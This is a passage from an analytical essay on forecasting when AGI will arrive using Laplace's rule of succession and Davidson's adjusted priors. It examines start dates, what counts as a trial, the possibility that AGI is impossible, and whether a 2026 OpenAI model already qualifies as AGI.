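If a count of failed years is enough to forecast AGI, it should also be enough to forecast the discovery of the philosopher's stone, which alchemists hoped would turn base metals into gold. At Shlegeris's talk, an audience member asked how the argument for AGI differed from an argument for anything else. Shlegeris used the example of summoning a demon next year, and answered that people had been trying for about 5,000 years. Laplace's rule gives that a chance of 1/5,002 for the next year, and about 0.2 per cent over the next decade.

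That chance is low only because people have been trying for so long. The rule gives a new magical project an even chance of success in its first year. If ten groups started ten unrelated projects today, the rule would predict about five successes within a year. It would also predict about one success every five years from a thousand projects that are each 5,000 years old.

Davidson replies that his version of the method would use different inputs for such goals. No serious scientific field is trying to make the philosopher's stone, so its first-trial probability should be much lower than AGI's. The search also began much earlier, and fewer people work on it now than in the past. Most importantly, there is more reason to think the stone is impossible. Most experts think AGI is feasible in principle, and the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist, whereas nobody has a working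 example of the stone.

These adjustments have a large effect. Suppose someone gives demon-summoning a 90 per cent chance of being impossible and, if it is possible, the same first-trial probability as AGI, 1/300. After 5,000 failures the annual chance is about one in 850,000. But the reply defends only the adjusted method. The objection still holds against Laplace's rule, which has no adjustable first-trial probability and gives no weight to impossibility. The reply also shows how heavily the answer depends on the inputs, since the formula gives a sensible answer about demons only if the forecaster starts with sensible beliefs about them.

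Being certain that a goal is impossible can also be a mistake. According to a note in the transcript of Shlegeris's talk, people did figure out alchemy in the early 1900s. This presumably refers to the transmutation of elements by nuclear reactions, which has never been a cheap way to make gold.

### If AGI might be impossible

To allow for the possibility that AGI never arrives, which Laplace's prior and its repaired versions exclude, a forecaster can set aside some initial belief, q, for AGI being impossible. That hypothesis gives any number of failures a probability of 1, so each year without AGI strengthens it. Let S be the probability that the other prior gave to the failures so far. The belief that AGI is impossible is then

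q/(q + (1 − q) × S).

Davidson takes q to be 20 per cent. With Laplace's prior for the remaining 80 per cent, S was 1/65 at the end of 2020, so the belief that AGI is impossible had grown to

0.2/(0.2 + 0.8/65) = 94.2 per cent.

That left 5.8 per cent for Laplace's prior, which gave AGI a 19.8 per cent chance by the end of 2036. Multiplying the two gave an overall chance of 1.1 per cent. In the online discussion, Davidson put the two results at 92 and 1.6 per cent. The formula doesn't reproduce those figures, but it does reproduce the 29 and 6.3 per cent he gave for a first-trial probability of 1/100.

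The correction strengthens his point that a forecaster who was more optimistic in 1956 can end up more pessimistic now. The next table shows the same calculation for the end of 2026.

| First-trial probability | Belief that AGI is impossible | AGI by end of 2036 if q is zero | AGI by end of 2036 if q is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 95% | 12.3% | 0.7% |
| 1/10 | 69% | 11.2% | 3.5% |
| 1/50 | 38% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
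| 1/100 | 30% | 5.6% | 3.9% |
| 1/300 | 24% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 1/1,000 | 21% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

In the last column, Laplace's prior gives about the same forecast as a first-trial probability of 1/1,000. The forecast is highest, at about 5 per cent, when the first-trial probability is near 1/35. Above that, the forecast falls because the failures make the optimistic prior less credible, which outweighs the effect of its optimism.

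The effect also appears when the initial belief is well below 20 per cent. With Laplace's prior, an initial belief of 1 per cent that AGI is impossible would have grown to 42 per cent by now, compared with only 1.2 per cent if the first-trial probability were 1/300. Haldane's remedy for the sunrise problem uses an initial belief of one half, which combined with Laplace's prior gives AGI a chance of 1/72², or 1 in 5,184, for 2027.

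Seventy years of failure are not good evidence that AGI is impossible. The calculation gives 95 per cent because it allows only two possibilities, that AGI is impossible or that it was probably very easy, and 70 years of failure have nearly ruled out the second. Adding a third possibility lowers that figure. Someone who starts with 20 per cent on impossibility, 40 per cent on Laplace's prior and 40 per cent on the 1/300 prior would, after 70 failures, have 38, 1 and 61 per cent on them.

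Davidson sees these jumps in the probability that AGI is impossible as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20 and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100. His central estimate gives a 10 per cent initial probability to AGI being impossible and uses a first-trial probability of 1/300 for the other 90 per cent. After 70 failures, the probability that AGI is impossible has risen only to 12 per cent. Including this possibility lowers the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 from 2.6 to 2.3 per cent.

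## The date from which failures are counted

Laplace's rule depends only on the number of failed years, so a forecaster has to choose the year to start counting from. The forecasts so far have counted from 1956. Counting from 2012 instead, when deep learning had its breakthrough, raises the estimated chance of AGI by the end of 2036 from 12 to 40 per cent, and counting from 1650 lowers it to 2.6 per cent.

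### What a start date must be

Davidson defines the start date as a time before which the failure to develop AGI gives us very little evidence about the chance of success afterwards. The date is obvious for some subjects, such as the collapse of a building, where the count of years without a collapse starts when the building is finished. It is less clear for AGI, because people can disagree about when the attempt to build it began and when it first had any chance of success.

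A year without AGI is weak evidence about p, the annual chance of AGI under present conditions, if nobody was trying to build it that year or if success was impossible for a reason that has since disappeared. Each proposed start date therefore implies a claim about what was missing before it.

The argument for counting failures from 1956 is that no field of AI research existed before then. The proposal for that year's Dartmouth workshop, as quoted in Open Philanthropy's notes, was to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. The founders were therefore aiming at something close to AGI from the beginning. Davidson mentions the objection that AI in 1956 was a new branch of computer science that might have turned out to be a fad, so treating it as a serious field from its first year relies partly on later knowledge.

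Davidson also considers 1945, the date he gives for the first digital computer. He defines AGI as software, so nobody could have run it without a computer. His date of 1650 is roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. That date fits his definition poorly, because the failure to build AGI before computers existed is hardly evidence about what people with computers can do.

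Davidson's latest start date, 2000, is roughly when $1 billion could first buy machines as fast as Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, 10^15 operations per second. If AGI needs about that much computing power, earlier attempts could not have succeeded, however good their ideas were. But the date depends on both the budget and the brain estimate. By Davidson's figures, computing became 10^11 times cheaper between 1956 and 2020, or ten times cheaper about every six years. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computation as Carlsmith estimated, the start date moves to about 2006. With a budget of $1 million instead of $1 billion, it moves to about 2017.

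A forecaster today might prefer to count failures from 2012, which is not among Davidson's dates. That year a deep neural network, a program that learns from examples through many layers of simple units, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the field soon adopted the method, known as deep learning. The argument for this date is that failures with older methods are weak evidence about deep learning. However, researchers had worked on neural networks since the 1950s, so some of the earlier failures involved the same general approach.

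### Laplace's rule with each date

If S is the start date, the number of failures at the end of 2026 is n = 2026 − S. The chance of AGI in the next year is 1/(n + 2), and the chance in the next ten years is 10/(n + 11).

| Start date | Failures | Chance in 2027 | Chance by end of 2036 | Chance by end of 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | 376 | 1/378 | 2.6% | 16% | 2403 |
| 1945 | 81 | 1/83 | 11% | 47% | 2108 |
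| 1956 | 70 | 1/72 | 12% | 51% | 2097 |
| 2000 | 26 | 1/28 | 27% | 73% | 2053 |
| 2012 | 14 | 1/16 | 40% | 83% | 2041 |

Moving the start date later by a given number of years subtracts that number from the denominator, which raises the annual chance more when the denominator is small. Moving it from 1945 to 1956 removes 11 failures and raises the annual chance by 15 per cent, while moving it from 2000 to 2012 removes 12 and raises the chance by 75 per cent. The uncertainty about the 2000 date matters for the same reason. A start in 2006 gives a 32 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2036, and a start in 2017 gives 50 per cent.

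Late starting dates produce high figures because Laplace's prior gives an even chance of success to the first year of the count, whichever year that is, and a late start leaves few failures to lower that chance. The high figures are not based on any information about deep learning or computing power. Someone who applied the rule at the end of 2012, with a count starting then, would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving in 2013 and a 93 per cent chance by the end of 2026.

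Davidson made a similar comparison at the end of 2020. With Laplace's prior, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 ranged from 7 per cent if failures are counted from 1800, which he associates with the industrial revolution, to 43 per cent if they are counted from 2000. He warned readers not to trust these values, because they depend on the probability that Laplace's prior gives to success on the first trial.

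### Why a lower first-trial probability removes most of the effect

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/M, the chance of AGI in the next ten years, after n years without it, is 10/(M + n + 9). The next table gives this chance as of the end of 2026.

| First-trial probability | 1650 | 1945 | 1956 | 2000 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 2.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 27.0% | 40.0% |
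| 1/50 | 2.3% | 7.1% | 7.8% | 11.8% | 13.7% |
| 1/100 | 2.1% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the start date from 1956 to 2012 raises the ten-year forecast only from 2.6 to 3.1 per cent. The prior already contains 299 virtual failures, so removing 56 real ones changes the annual chance only from 1/370 to 1/314. Even a count that began at the end of 2026, with no failures, would give only 3.2 per cent for the following ten years, compared with 91 per cent under Laplace's prior.

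The start date makes more difference when there are fewer virtual successes. With half a virtual success, each failure adds two to the denominator of the annual chance instead of one. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, the annual chance is 1/440 when failures are counted from 1956 and 1/328 when they are counted from 2012. The later date raises the chance by 34 per cent, compared with 18 per cent under one virtual success.

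These comparisons use the same first-trial probability for every start date, which someone who favours a late date might not accept. Davidson derived 1/300 from how long ambitious fields take to reach their goals after they start trying. Anyone who thinks AGI first became achievable in 2012, after decades of preparation, has a reason to give 2013 a higher chance than Davidson gives 1957. A first-trial probability of 1/50 and a 2012 start give a 13.7 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2036, compared with 2.6 per cent for 1/300 and a 1956 start. Most of that difference comes from the higher first-trial probability, since changing the date alone adds only half a percentage point.

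Davidson also suggests a later start as a partial answer to the objection that AGI requires many steps and could not have arrived in the field's first years. Someone who thinks success was impossible for the first ten years can count from 1966. This raises the latest forecast for 2036 from 12.3 to 14.1 per cent under Laplace's prior, and from 2.6 to 2.7 per cent with a first-trial probability of 1/300. Davidson admits that the chance would really have risen gradually instead of jumping from zero in 1966.

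### Counting from 5000 BC

One could also argue for a much earlier date. People have tried to automate parts of their work since society began, and AGI would automate all of it, so perhaps the attempt to build AGI began then too. Davidson considers a start in 5000 BC. If every year since then counts equally, there have been about 7,025 failures, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 0.14 per cent under either Laplace's prior or a first-trial probability of 1/300.

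Epoch AI points out that this calculation assumes a constant annual chance, which wrongly implies that AGI was as likely to appear in any year of the ancient world as it is today. Technology now advances much faster by every measure Davidson knows of, so a year in ancient Egypt should count as a small fraction of a trial.

He tries three ways of setting the fraction. The first uses world population, assuming that twice as many people make twice as much progress. The second uses the percentage growth of the world economy, which is closer to technological progress but harder to measure for ancient times. The third uses the percentage growth of income per person in France, because France has usable data and was near the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. Each time, he scales the fractions so that a year between 1956 and 2020 counts, on average, as one trial. The table adds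 six full trials for 2021 to 2026.

| Weight given to early years | Trials before 1956 | By end of 2036, Laplace | By end of 2036, first-trial probability 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.3% | 2.6% |
| French income growth | 139 | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| World population | 168 | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| World economic growth | 220 | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Same as modern years | 6,955 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

The weighting reduces nearly 7,000 years to between 139 and 220 trials, so an average year before 1956 counts for 2 to 3 per cent of a modern one. The French figure is probably too low. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Davidson expects it to understate ancient progress, which often increased population instead of incomes.

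The correction also applies to a count that starts in 1650. The three centuries from 1650 to 1956 are part of the seven millennia before 1956, so they cannot contain more weighted trials than the whole period. Under Laplace's prior, a count from 1650 therefore gives a probability of AGI in the next ten years of at least 3.3 to 4.5 per cent, depending on the measure, instead of 2.6 per cent.

An early start has exactly the same effect as a lower first-trial probability in 1956. Open Philanthropy's notes give the example of someone who starts in 5000 BC at 1/100 and counts 139 trials before 1956. This person's belief in 1956 is the same as that of someone who starts then at 1/239. (The general formula in the notes multiplies the earlier failures by the number of virtual successes, when it should divide by it. The two agree only for one virtual success.)

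Applying the same conversion to Laplace's prior gives a first-trial probability in 1956 of between 1/222 and 1/141. This is within the range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 that Davidson reached by comparing AGI with other technologies. The agreement is interesting but weak, because starting before 5000 BC would add trials and lower the figure further. Laplace's even chance now applies to the first trial's worth of ancient progress, where it is just as implausible but has much less effect on a forecast made today.

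### Averaging over several dates

A forecaster who finds several start dates plausible can give each a weight, as Davidson recommends for any uncertain input, and then adjust those weights to account for the failures, as with competing priors.

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to 1956, 2000 and 2012 as start dates and uses Laplace's prior with each. Under that prior, the probability of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1).

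| Start date | Probability of the failures | Weight before | Weight after | Chance in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 1/71 | 33% | 12% | 1/72 |
| 2000 | 1/27 | 33% | 31% | 1/28 |
| 2012 | 1/15 | 33% | 57% | 1/16 |

To get the new weights, divide each probability in the second column by the sum of all three, which is 0.118. The combined annual chance is then

0.12/72 + 0.31/28 + 0.57/16 = 4.8 per cent.

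Without the change in weights, it would be 3.7 per cent. The combined chance for the ten years to the end of 2036 is 33 per cent with the change and 26 per cent without it.

So in this calculation, 70 years of failure make the forecast more optimistic. Laplace's prior makes long runs of failure very improbable, so the 70 failures since 1956 count more heavily against that starting date than the 14 failures since 2012 count against 2012. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the failures are unsurprising for all three dates. The weights become 30, 34 and 36 per cent, and the annual chance is about 0.3 per cent whether or not the weights are updated.

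The shift towards late dates also depends on the assumption that AGI was impossible before the start date. In the table, anyone who counts from 2012 therefore gives the failures from 1957 to 2012 a probability of 1. The definition of a start date requires only that the earlier failures are poor evidence about the later chance, which could also be true if AI research had one unknown annual chance of producing AGI before 2012 and an unrelated one afterwards.

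If the forecaster uses Laplace's prior for each of those chances, the version with a break in 2012 gives the whole record a probability of 1/57 × 1/15, or 1/855. A break in 2000 gives 1/45 × 1/27, or 1/1,215. Both are far below the 1/71 for a single count from 1956. That count now gets 88 per cent of the weight, and the combined annual chance falls from 4.8 to 1.9 per cent. The 2012 date gains weight relative to 1956 only if the forecaster would have put the chance of no AGI by the end of 2012 at 21 per cent or more.

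### Choosing the date in hindsight

Davidson thinks the initial weights must ignore the failures. It would be wrong, for example, to give a version little initial weight because it predicted early success, since updating on the failures already lowers its weight. This principle is a problem for late start dates, because nobody in 1956 could have given a one-third weight to 2012 in particular. At most, they could have thought that the real attempt might begin later, and spread that belief over many possible years.

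Suppose a forecaster gives equal initial weight to every start date from 1956 to 2026 and again treats AGI as impossible before each one. Under Laplace's prior, the combined chance of AGI in 2027 is

(1 − 1/72) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/71) = 0.986/4.847 = 20 per cent.

Nearly half of the weight falls on dates from 2022 onwards, only because so few failures have followed them. The same calculation with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 0.3 per cent. Under Laplace's prior, adding more recent dates therefore makes AGI look closer, whether or not anything happened in those years.

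Picking a single recent date has a similar effect. Around 1980, companies began to adopt expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. A forecaster who restarted the count then would have given AGI a 91 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 1990. Restarting in 2012 would have given the same chance by the end of 2022. Anyone who restarts the count after each apparent breakthrough returns to an even chance of AGI in the following year, and the failures never accumulate enough to correct that estimate.

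People usually choose 2012 because of what deep learning has achieved since. Davidson's isolated observer learns nothing about the methods or achievements of AI research, so they could not choose it for that reason. The 2000 date has less of this problem. It relies on an estimate of the brain's computation that Carlsmith made much later, but not on any progress in AI after 2000. The 1956 date has a similar advantage, since anyone who read the founders' proposal at the time could have started counting then.

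Recent progress may well be strong evidence that AGI is near, and a forecaster can include it without changing the start date. Under Laplace's prior, counting from 1956 gives odds of 10 to 71 that AGI arrives by the end of 2036, and counting from 2012 gives odds of 10 to 15. The later start date therefore multiplies the odds by 71/15, or about 4.7. Evidence would have the same effect if it were 4.7 times as probable given that AGI arrives by the end of 2036 as given that it doesn't. Progress since 2012 might justify that factor or a much larger one, but the forecaster should argue for it directly. Someone who counts from 2012 because of recent progress and then raises the forecast again for the same reason counts that progress twice.

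## What counts as a failed trial, and as success

The number of failures depends on what counts as a trial as well as on the start date. The forecasts so far treat each year as one trial, so 1957, when only a handful of people worked on AI, counts as much as 2026. If a trial is one researcher's work for one year, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 under Laplace's rule rises from 12 per cent to about 65 per cent.

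### Researcher-years as trials

Let R be the total number of researcher-years so far and R′ the total by some later date. Laplace's rule gives a chance of (R + 1)/(R′ + 1) that all the trials in between fail. Since R is large, the ones hardly matter, and

chance of AGI by the later date = 1 − R/R′.

The chance of AGI by a later date is the fraction of all the effort up to that date that still lies ahead. Davidson's central figure for the growth of AI research is 11 per cent a year. At that rate, total effort grows by a factor of 1.11^10, or 2.84, in ten years, so the chance of AGI in that time is 1 − 1/2.84, or 65 per cent. The median wait is less than seven years.

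Under this definition, the annual chance of AGI stays at 1 − 1/1.11, or 9.9 per cent, as long as the growth continues. Each failed year lowers the estimated chance per researcher-year, but the next year has enough additional researchers to cancel the reduction. Davidson considers this unreasonable, because even after a thousand years of failure the forecaster would still give AGI the same chance of arriving in the next year.

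He prefers to treat each 1 per cent increase in total effort as a trial. If effort grows by 11 per cent a year, there are ln(1.11)/ln(1.01), or 10.5, trials a year. That makes 734 failures in the past 70 years and 105 trials in the next ten, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 105/(734 + 1 + 105), or 12.5 per cent. Any other steady growth rate gives nearly the same answer, because it changes the numbers of past and future trials by the same proportion.

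A change in the growth rate does affect the forecast. If effort grew by 5 per cent a year for fifty years and by 11 per cent since, and continues at 11 per cent, the ten-year chance is 19 per cent. If the number of researchers instead grew by 11 per cent a year for 70 years and stops growing now, the chance is 9 per cent. If each researcher-year counted as a trial, the chance in this second case would still be 50 per cent, because ten more years at the present level would double the total effort so far.

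### Diminishing returns

If each researcher-year counts as one trial, the ten-thousandth adds as much to the chance of AGI as the tenth. If a trial is instead a 1 per cent increase in total researcher-years, each additional researcher-year adds less than the one before. A field with 1,000 researcher-years behind it needs ten more for the next trial, and a field with 100,000 needs 1,000 more.

Davidson also tried an intermediate definition, where a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the number of researchers working in a given year. This assumes that adding researchers in the same year has diminishing returns, but earlier work doesn't make later work less productive. If the number of researchers starts very small and grows at a steady rate, the number of trials per year rises linearly and the total rises with the square of time. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 − (70/80)², or 23 per cent, chance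 of AGI in the next ten years.

He bases his preference on a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of technological progress = δ × L × A^φ,

where L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and δ is a constant. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make later research more productive, and if it is negative they make it less productive. Jones argued that φ is below 1. With φ equal to 1, a growing number of researchers would have made technology grow at an ever faster percentage rate, but in the twentieth century that rate stayed roughly constant while the number of researchers grew exponentially.

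If φ is below 1, the equation makes A proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)). Each 1 per cent increase in total effort therefore raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage, which is about 2 per cent if φ is ½. Davidson also assumes that every 1 per cent improvement in technology is equally likely to produce AGI. He defends this judgement by arguing that nobody knows even roughly how much progress AGI requires.

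Treating researcher-years as equal trials would, under the same assumption, require φ to be exactly 1, and Davidson knows of no evidence for that. The alternative is to assume that equal absolute improvements in technology are equally likely to produce AGI. (That also requires φ to be zero, a condition he leaves out.)

Lowering the first-trial probability doesn't solve the problem with counting researcher-years as trials. Suppose someone in 1956 gave AGI an even chance of needing more than K researcher-years. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI reaches 25 per cent when total effort is K/3 and 75 per cent when it is 3K. If total effort grows 11 per cent a year, it rises ninefold in 21 years, so the middle half of the probability falls within a 21-year period, whatever K is. The forecast is surprisingly precise about the date even if the forecaster had no idea how hard AGI was. Davidson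 objects to a forecast that peaks in this way because he sees no reason to think AGI much more likely after 50 years of research than after 30 or 70.

### How fast effort grows

With a low first-trial probability, the growth rate matters even if trials are 1 per cent increases. Davidson's 1/300 came from comparisons with other research fields, so he assumes it suits a field growing at a typical rate, which he takes to be 4.3 per cent a year, the average growth of US research effort from 1930 to 2014. At 11 per cent growth, AI research has as many trials in one year as a typical field has in ln(1.11)/ln(1.043), or 2.5, years. The 70 years of failure then count as 174 and the next ten years as 25, while the virtual failures stay at 299. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 25/(299 + 174 + 25), or 5.0 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent when each calendar year counts once.

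Davidson had no direct count of AI researchers, so his 11 per cent comes from the growth of peer-reviewed papers over the twenty years to 2019. Attendance at the largest conferences grew by 21 per cent a year from 2011 to 2018, while another set of publication data showed only 3 per cent a year in the decade to 2019. The table covers that range so that readers can use a more recent figure if they have one.

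| Growth of effort per year | AGI by end of 2036, researcher-years, Laplace | 1% increases, Laplace | 1% increases, first-trial probability 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 12% | 2.0% |
| 7% | 49% | 12% | 3.8% |
| 11% | 65% | 12% | 5.0% |
| 16% | 77% | 12% | 6.1% |
| 21% | 85% | 12% | 6.8% |

A trial can also be a 1 per cent increase in the computation used for the largest training run. Davidson starts from the amount of computation one dollar could buy in 1956. His figures imply that the largest run had grown by 17.7 orders of magnitude by 2020, and would grow by another 3.3 or 6.3 by 2036, depending on spending. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then 16 per cent (3.3/21) with the lower growth and 26 per cent (6.3/24) with the higher.

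To use a lower first-trial probability here, he has to decide how many doublings of computation are worth one doubling of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms reduced the computation needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research effort roughly doubles in seven years at 11 per cent annual growth, so he treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecasts are then 7 and 13 per cent. If one doubling of research is worth one doubling of computation, they are 13 and 22 per cent.

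At the end of 2020, Davidson found that under Laplace's prior the chance of AGI by 2036 ranged from 14 to 71 per cent, depending only on the definition of a trial. The 71 per cent comes from defining trials in researcher-years. The formula above gives 71 per cent if effort grows by about 8 per cent a year, and 81 per cent if it grows by 11 per cent a year. With the first-trial probabilities he prefers, his central estimates were much closer together, at 4 per cent for calendar years, 8 per cent for research effort and 15 per cent for computation.

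### Years in which AGI was impossible

The argument for a late start date also applies to individual years in which AGI was impossible. If a forecaster leaves out d such years, Laplace's rule gives a chance of AGI of 1/(72 − d) in the next year and 10/(81 − d) in the next ten.

One reason to leave out a year is that hardly anyone was trying to build a general system then. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who made AGI a field of its own, as recalling that in the 1990s people took anyone who talked about real thinking machines for "a nutcase". Dropping that decade leaves 60 failures and raises the chance of AGI within ten years from 12 to 14 per cent. Dropping thirty years raises it to 20 per cent, and dropping fifty raises it to 32. Only the number of dropped years matters, so a gap in the middle has the same effect as starting the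 count that many years later.

The formulas depend on the ratio of future to past effort, so the fraction of AI research aimed at general intelligence doesn't affect the forecast if it stays constant, however small it is. A rising fraction makes AGI more likely. If 1 per cent of past effort and 10 per cent of the next decade's effort go towards AGI, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 29 per cent instead of 12, assuming 11 per cent growth and counting each 1 per cent increase as a trial.

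A failed year should be left out of the count only for some reason other than the failure itself. Otherwise, one could say in hindsight that success was impossible in every failed year because something necessary must have been missing. Leaving out all those years would reduce the count to zero and bring back Laplace's even chance for the next year. A shortage of computing power can qualify as a reason, as it did for the start date of 2000, but not having found the right method cannot, because that is true of every failure.

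The same reasoning applies to future years. Davidson suggests that readers who think current systems are too far from AGI to get there soon should assume failure for the years they rule out. When he assumed failure up to the end of 2025, his overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 8.0 to 4.6 per cent. For someone who is now certain that AGI can't arrive before 2030, the possible years are the seven from 2030 to 2036. If success is impossible from 2027 to 2029, failure in those years is no evidence, so they should be left out of the count. That gives 7/78, or 9.0 per cent, whereas counting them as failures gives 7/81, or 8.6 per cent.

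### The same chance for every unmet goal

Laplace's rule uses only whether each trial succeeded, so it gives the same chance to every goal that nobody has reached since 1956. At the end of 1996, it gave a 1/42 chance that a computer would beat the world chess champion in a match the next year, and the same chance to the arrival of AGI and of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at virtually every cognitive task). IBM's Deep Blue won such a match in 1997. The other two goals were plainly harder, but the rule did not account for this because all three had the same number of failures.

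These equal chances are incoherent when one goal includes another. A superintelligence would also be an AGI, so superintelligence can't arrive before AGI. If both have the same chance of arriving by every date, such as 12.3 per cent by the end of 2036, the forecaster must be certain that they will arrive in the same year. The arrival of AGI would also leave the forecast for superintelligence at 1/72 a year, since superintelligence would still have 70 failures and no successes.

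Dividing a goal into mutually exclusive parts causes a different contradiction. Nobody has built AGI in Japan since 1956, so the rule gives a 1/72 chance that Japan will be the first country to build it next year, and the same chance for every other country. For a hundred countries the chances add up to 139 per cent, although the rule gives only a 1.4 per cent chance that AGI will be built anywhere next year.

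To avoid such contradictions, the forecaster has to decide how the goals are related before applying the rule. For example, they can start counting trials for superintelligence only when AGI arrives. If Laplace's prior applies to both steps, AGI still has a 12.3 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2036, and superintelligence has an 8.9 per cent chance. This is coherent, but it gives superintelligence an even chance of arriving in the year after AGI, which is no better justified than the even chance Laplace's prior gives AGI in 1957.

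Davidson considers the objection that his method would give similar forecasts for grandmaster-level chess AI, AGI and superintelligence. He replies that the forecasts can differ if the forecaster gives each goal a different first-trial probability, or a different initial probability of being impossible. He admits that these judgements are too rough to reflect small changes in the definition of AGI. Such changes matter more once some systems may already meet one definition but not another.

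### Has AGI already arrived?

Within days of OpenAI releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang claimed that AGI had arrived. Brockman said "For me personally, I do think we're there", as AGI Society records. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Nobody can score a year as a success or failure by whether AGI in that sense has arrived.

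Under some definitions, AGI arrived before Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that large language models were already AGI, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They define AGI by the range of tasks a system can attempt, not by how well it does them. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, disagrees. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do. Goertzel thinks that Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Davidson's definition requires a system only to match people, so Goertzel's first point doesn't count against Astra under that definition.

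OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that deciding which work is economically valuable is a value judgement. She doesn't think the public evidence shows that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to test it against.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to make AGI measurable in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and score systems from 0 to 100 per cent on abilities that psychologists test in people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 58. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that the score is a simple average, so strong abilities can hide the near absence of others, such as long-term memory. The objection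 affects how close to AGI a system appears, but not whether it qualifies, because an average of 100 requires full marks in every area.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises two further problems with definitions of this kind. The definitions don't state whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted, and a test designed for people may measure something different in a machine.

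Astra's results show how much a verdict can depend on the test conditions. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments, it scored 62.7 per cent with the standard test software and 99.9 per cent with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. If the pass mark were 80 per cent, the first result would count as a failure and the second as a success. On most levels Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

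Outside researchers said in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* that Astra's record scores relied on heavily optimised prompts. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Davidson's definition requires AGI to perform "virtually any" cognitive task, so a few such gaps might not disqualify Astra, but many would.

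Davidson's definition is easier to meet in one respect, because it lets several systems share the tasks. AGI Society gives the example of a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. Independent experts have not yet examined it. The proof is weak evidence about Astra alone, but Davidson would count the two models' abilities together. Still, the published scores don't show that current systems, even together, match people on virtually every task at no greater cost, so 2026 counts as a failure here.

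### If the latest years are not failures

People disagree about how to score the years 2023 to 2026, but leaving them out makes little difference to the forecast. Without them, the count is 66 failures, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years rises from 12.3 to 13.0 per cent. Scoring any of those years as a success would mean that AGI had already arrived, so there would be nothing left to forecast.

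A forecaster who is unsure can give some probability, c, to AGI having already arrived. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that it exists by the end of 2036 is then

c + (1 − c) × 10/81.

This is 21 per cent if c is 10 per cent, and 56 per cent if c is 50 per cent. A small doubt about whether AGI already exists can therefore change the forecast more than switching from Laplace's prior to Jeffreys' does.

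The rule can help to set c. Davidson's isolated observer is told each year whether AGI exists, but suppose that for 2026 the observer was told only that experts disagreed. After 69 failures, the rule put the chance of AGI arriving in 2026 at 1/71, or odds of 1 to 70. If such a dispute is ten times as likely in a year when AGI arrives as in a year when it doesn't, the odds become 10 to 70. That makes c 12.5 per cent, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 23 per cent.

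If AGI arrived in 2026, Laplace's prior would still have done worse over the whole record since 1956 than a prior that treats calendar years as trials and sets the first-trial probability at 1/300. At the end of 2020, Laplace's prior gave AGI an 8.5 per cent chance of arriving within six years, compared with 1.6 per cent under the other prior. But it had also put much more probability on the early years, when AGI did not arrive. Seen from 1956, the chance of 69 failures followed by a success in 2026 was 1 in 4,970 under Laplace's prior and about 1 in 454 under the other.

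A forecaster has to keep the same definition of AGI for the whole count. Musser describes how the field used to redraw the line between human and machine intelligence after each advance, such as victories at chess and Go, so that machines always fell short. If a forecaster tightens the definition whenever a system meets it, every year will count as a failure whatever anyone builds, and the number of failures will be no evidence about when AGI arrives.

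## A constant chance in a field that makes progress

Laplace's rule assumes that the annual chance p was the same in 1957 as it will be in 2027. Under this assumption, a year without AGI is evidence about p, but the research done that year does not raise p. In practice, research builds on earlier results. In 1957 nobody had the computers, data or methods that researchers use now, so the 70 failures since then were not repeats of a single experiment.

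### The light-bulb argument

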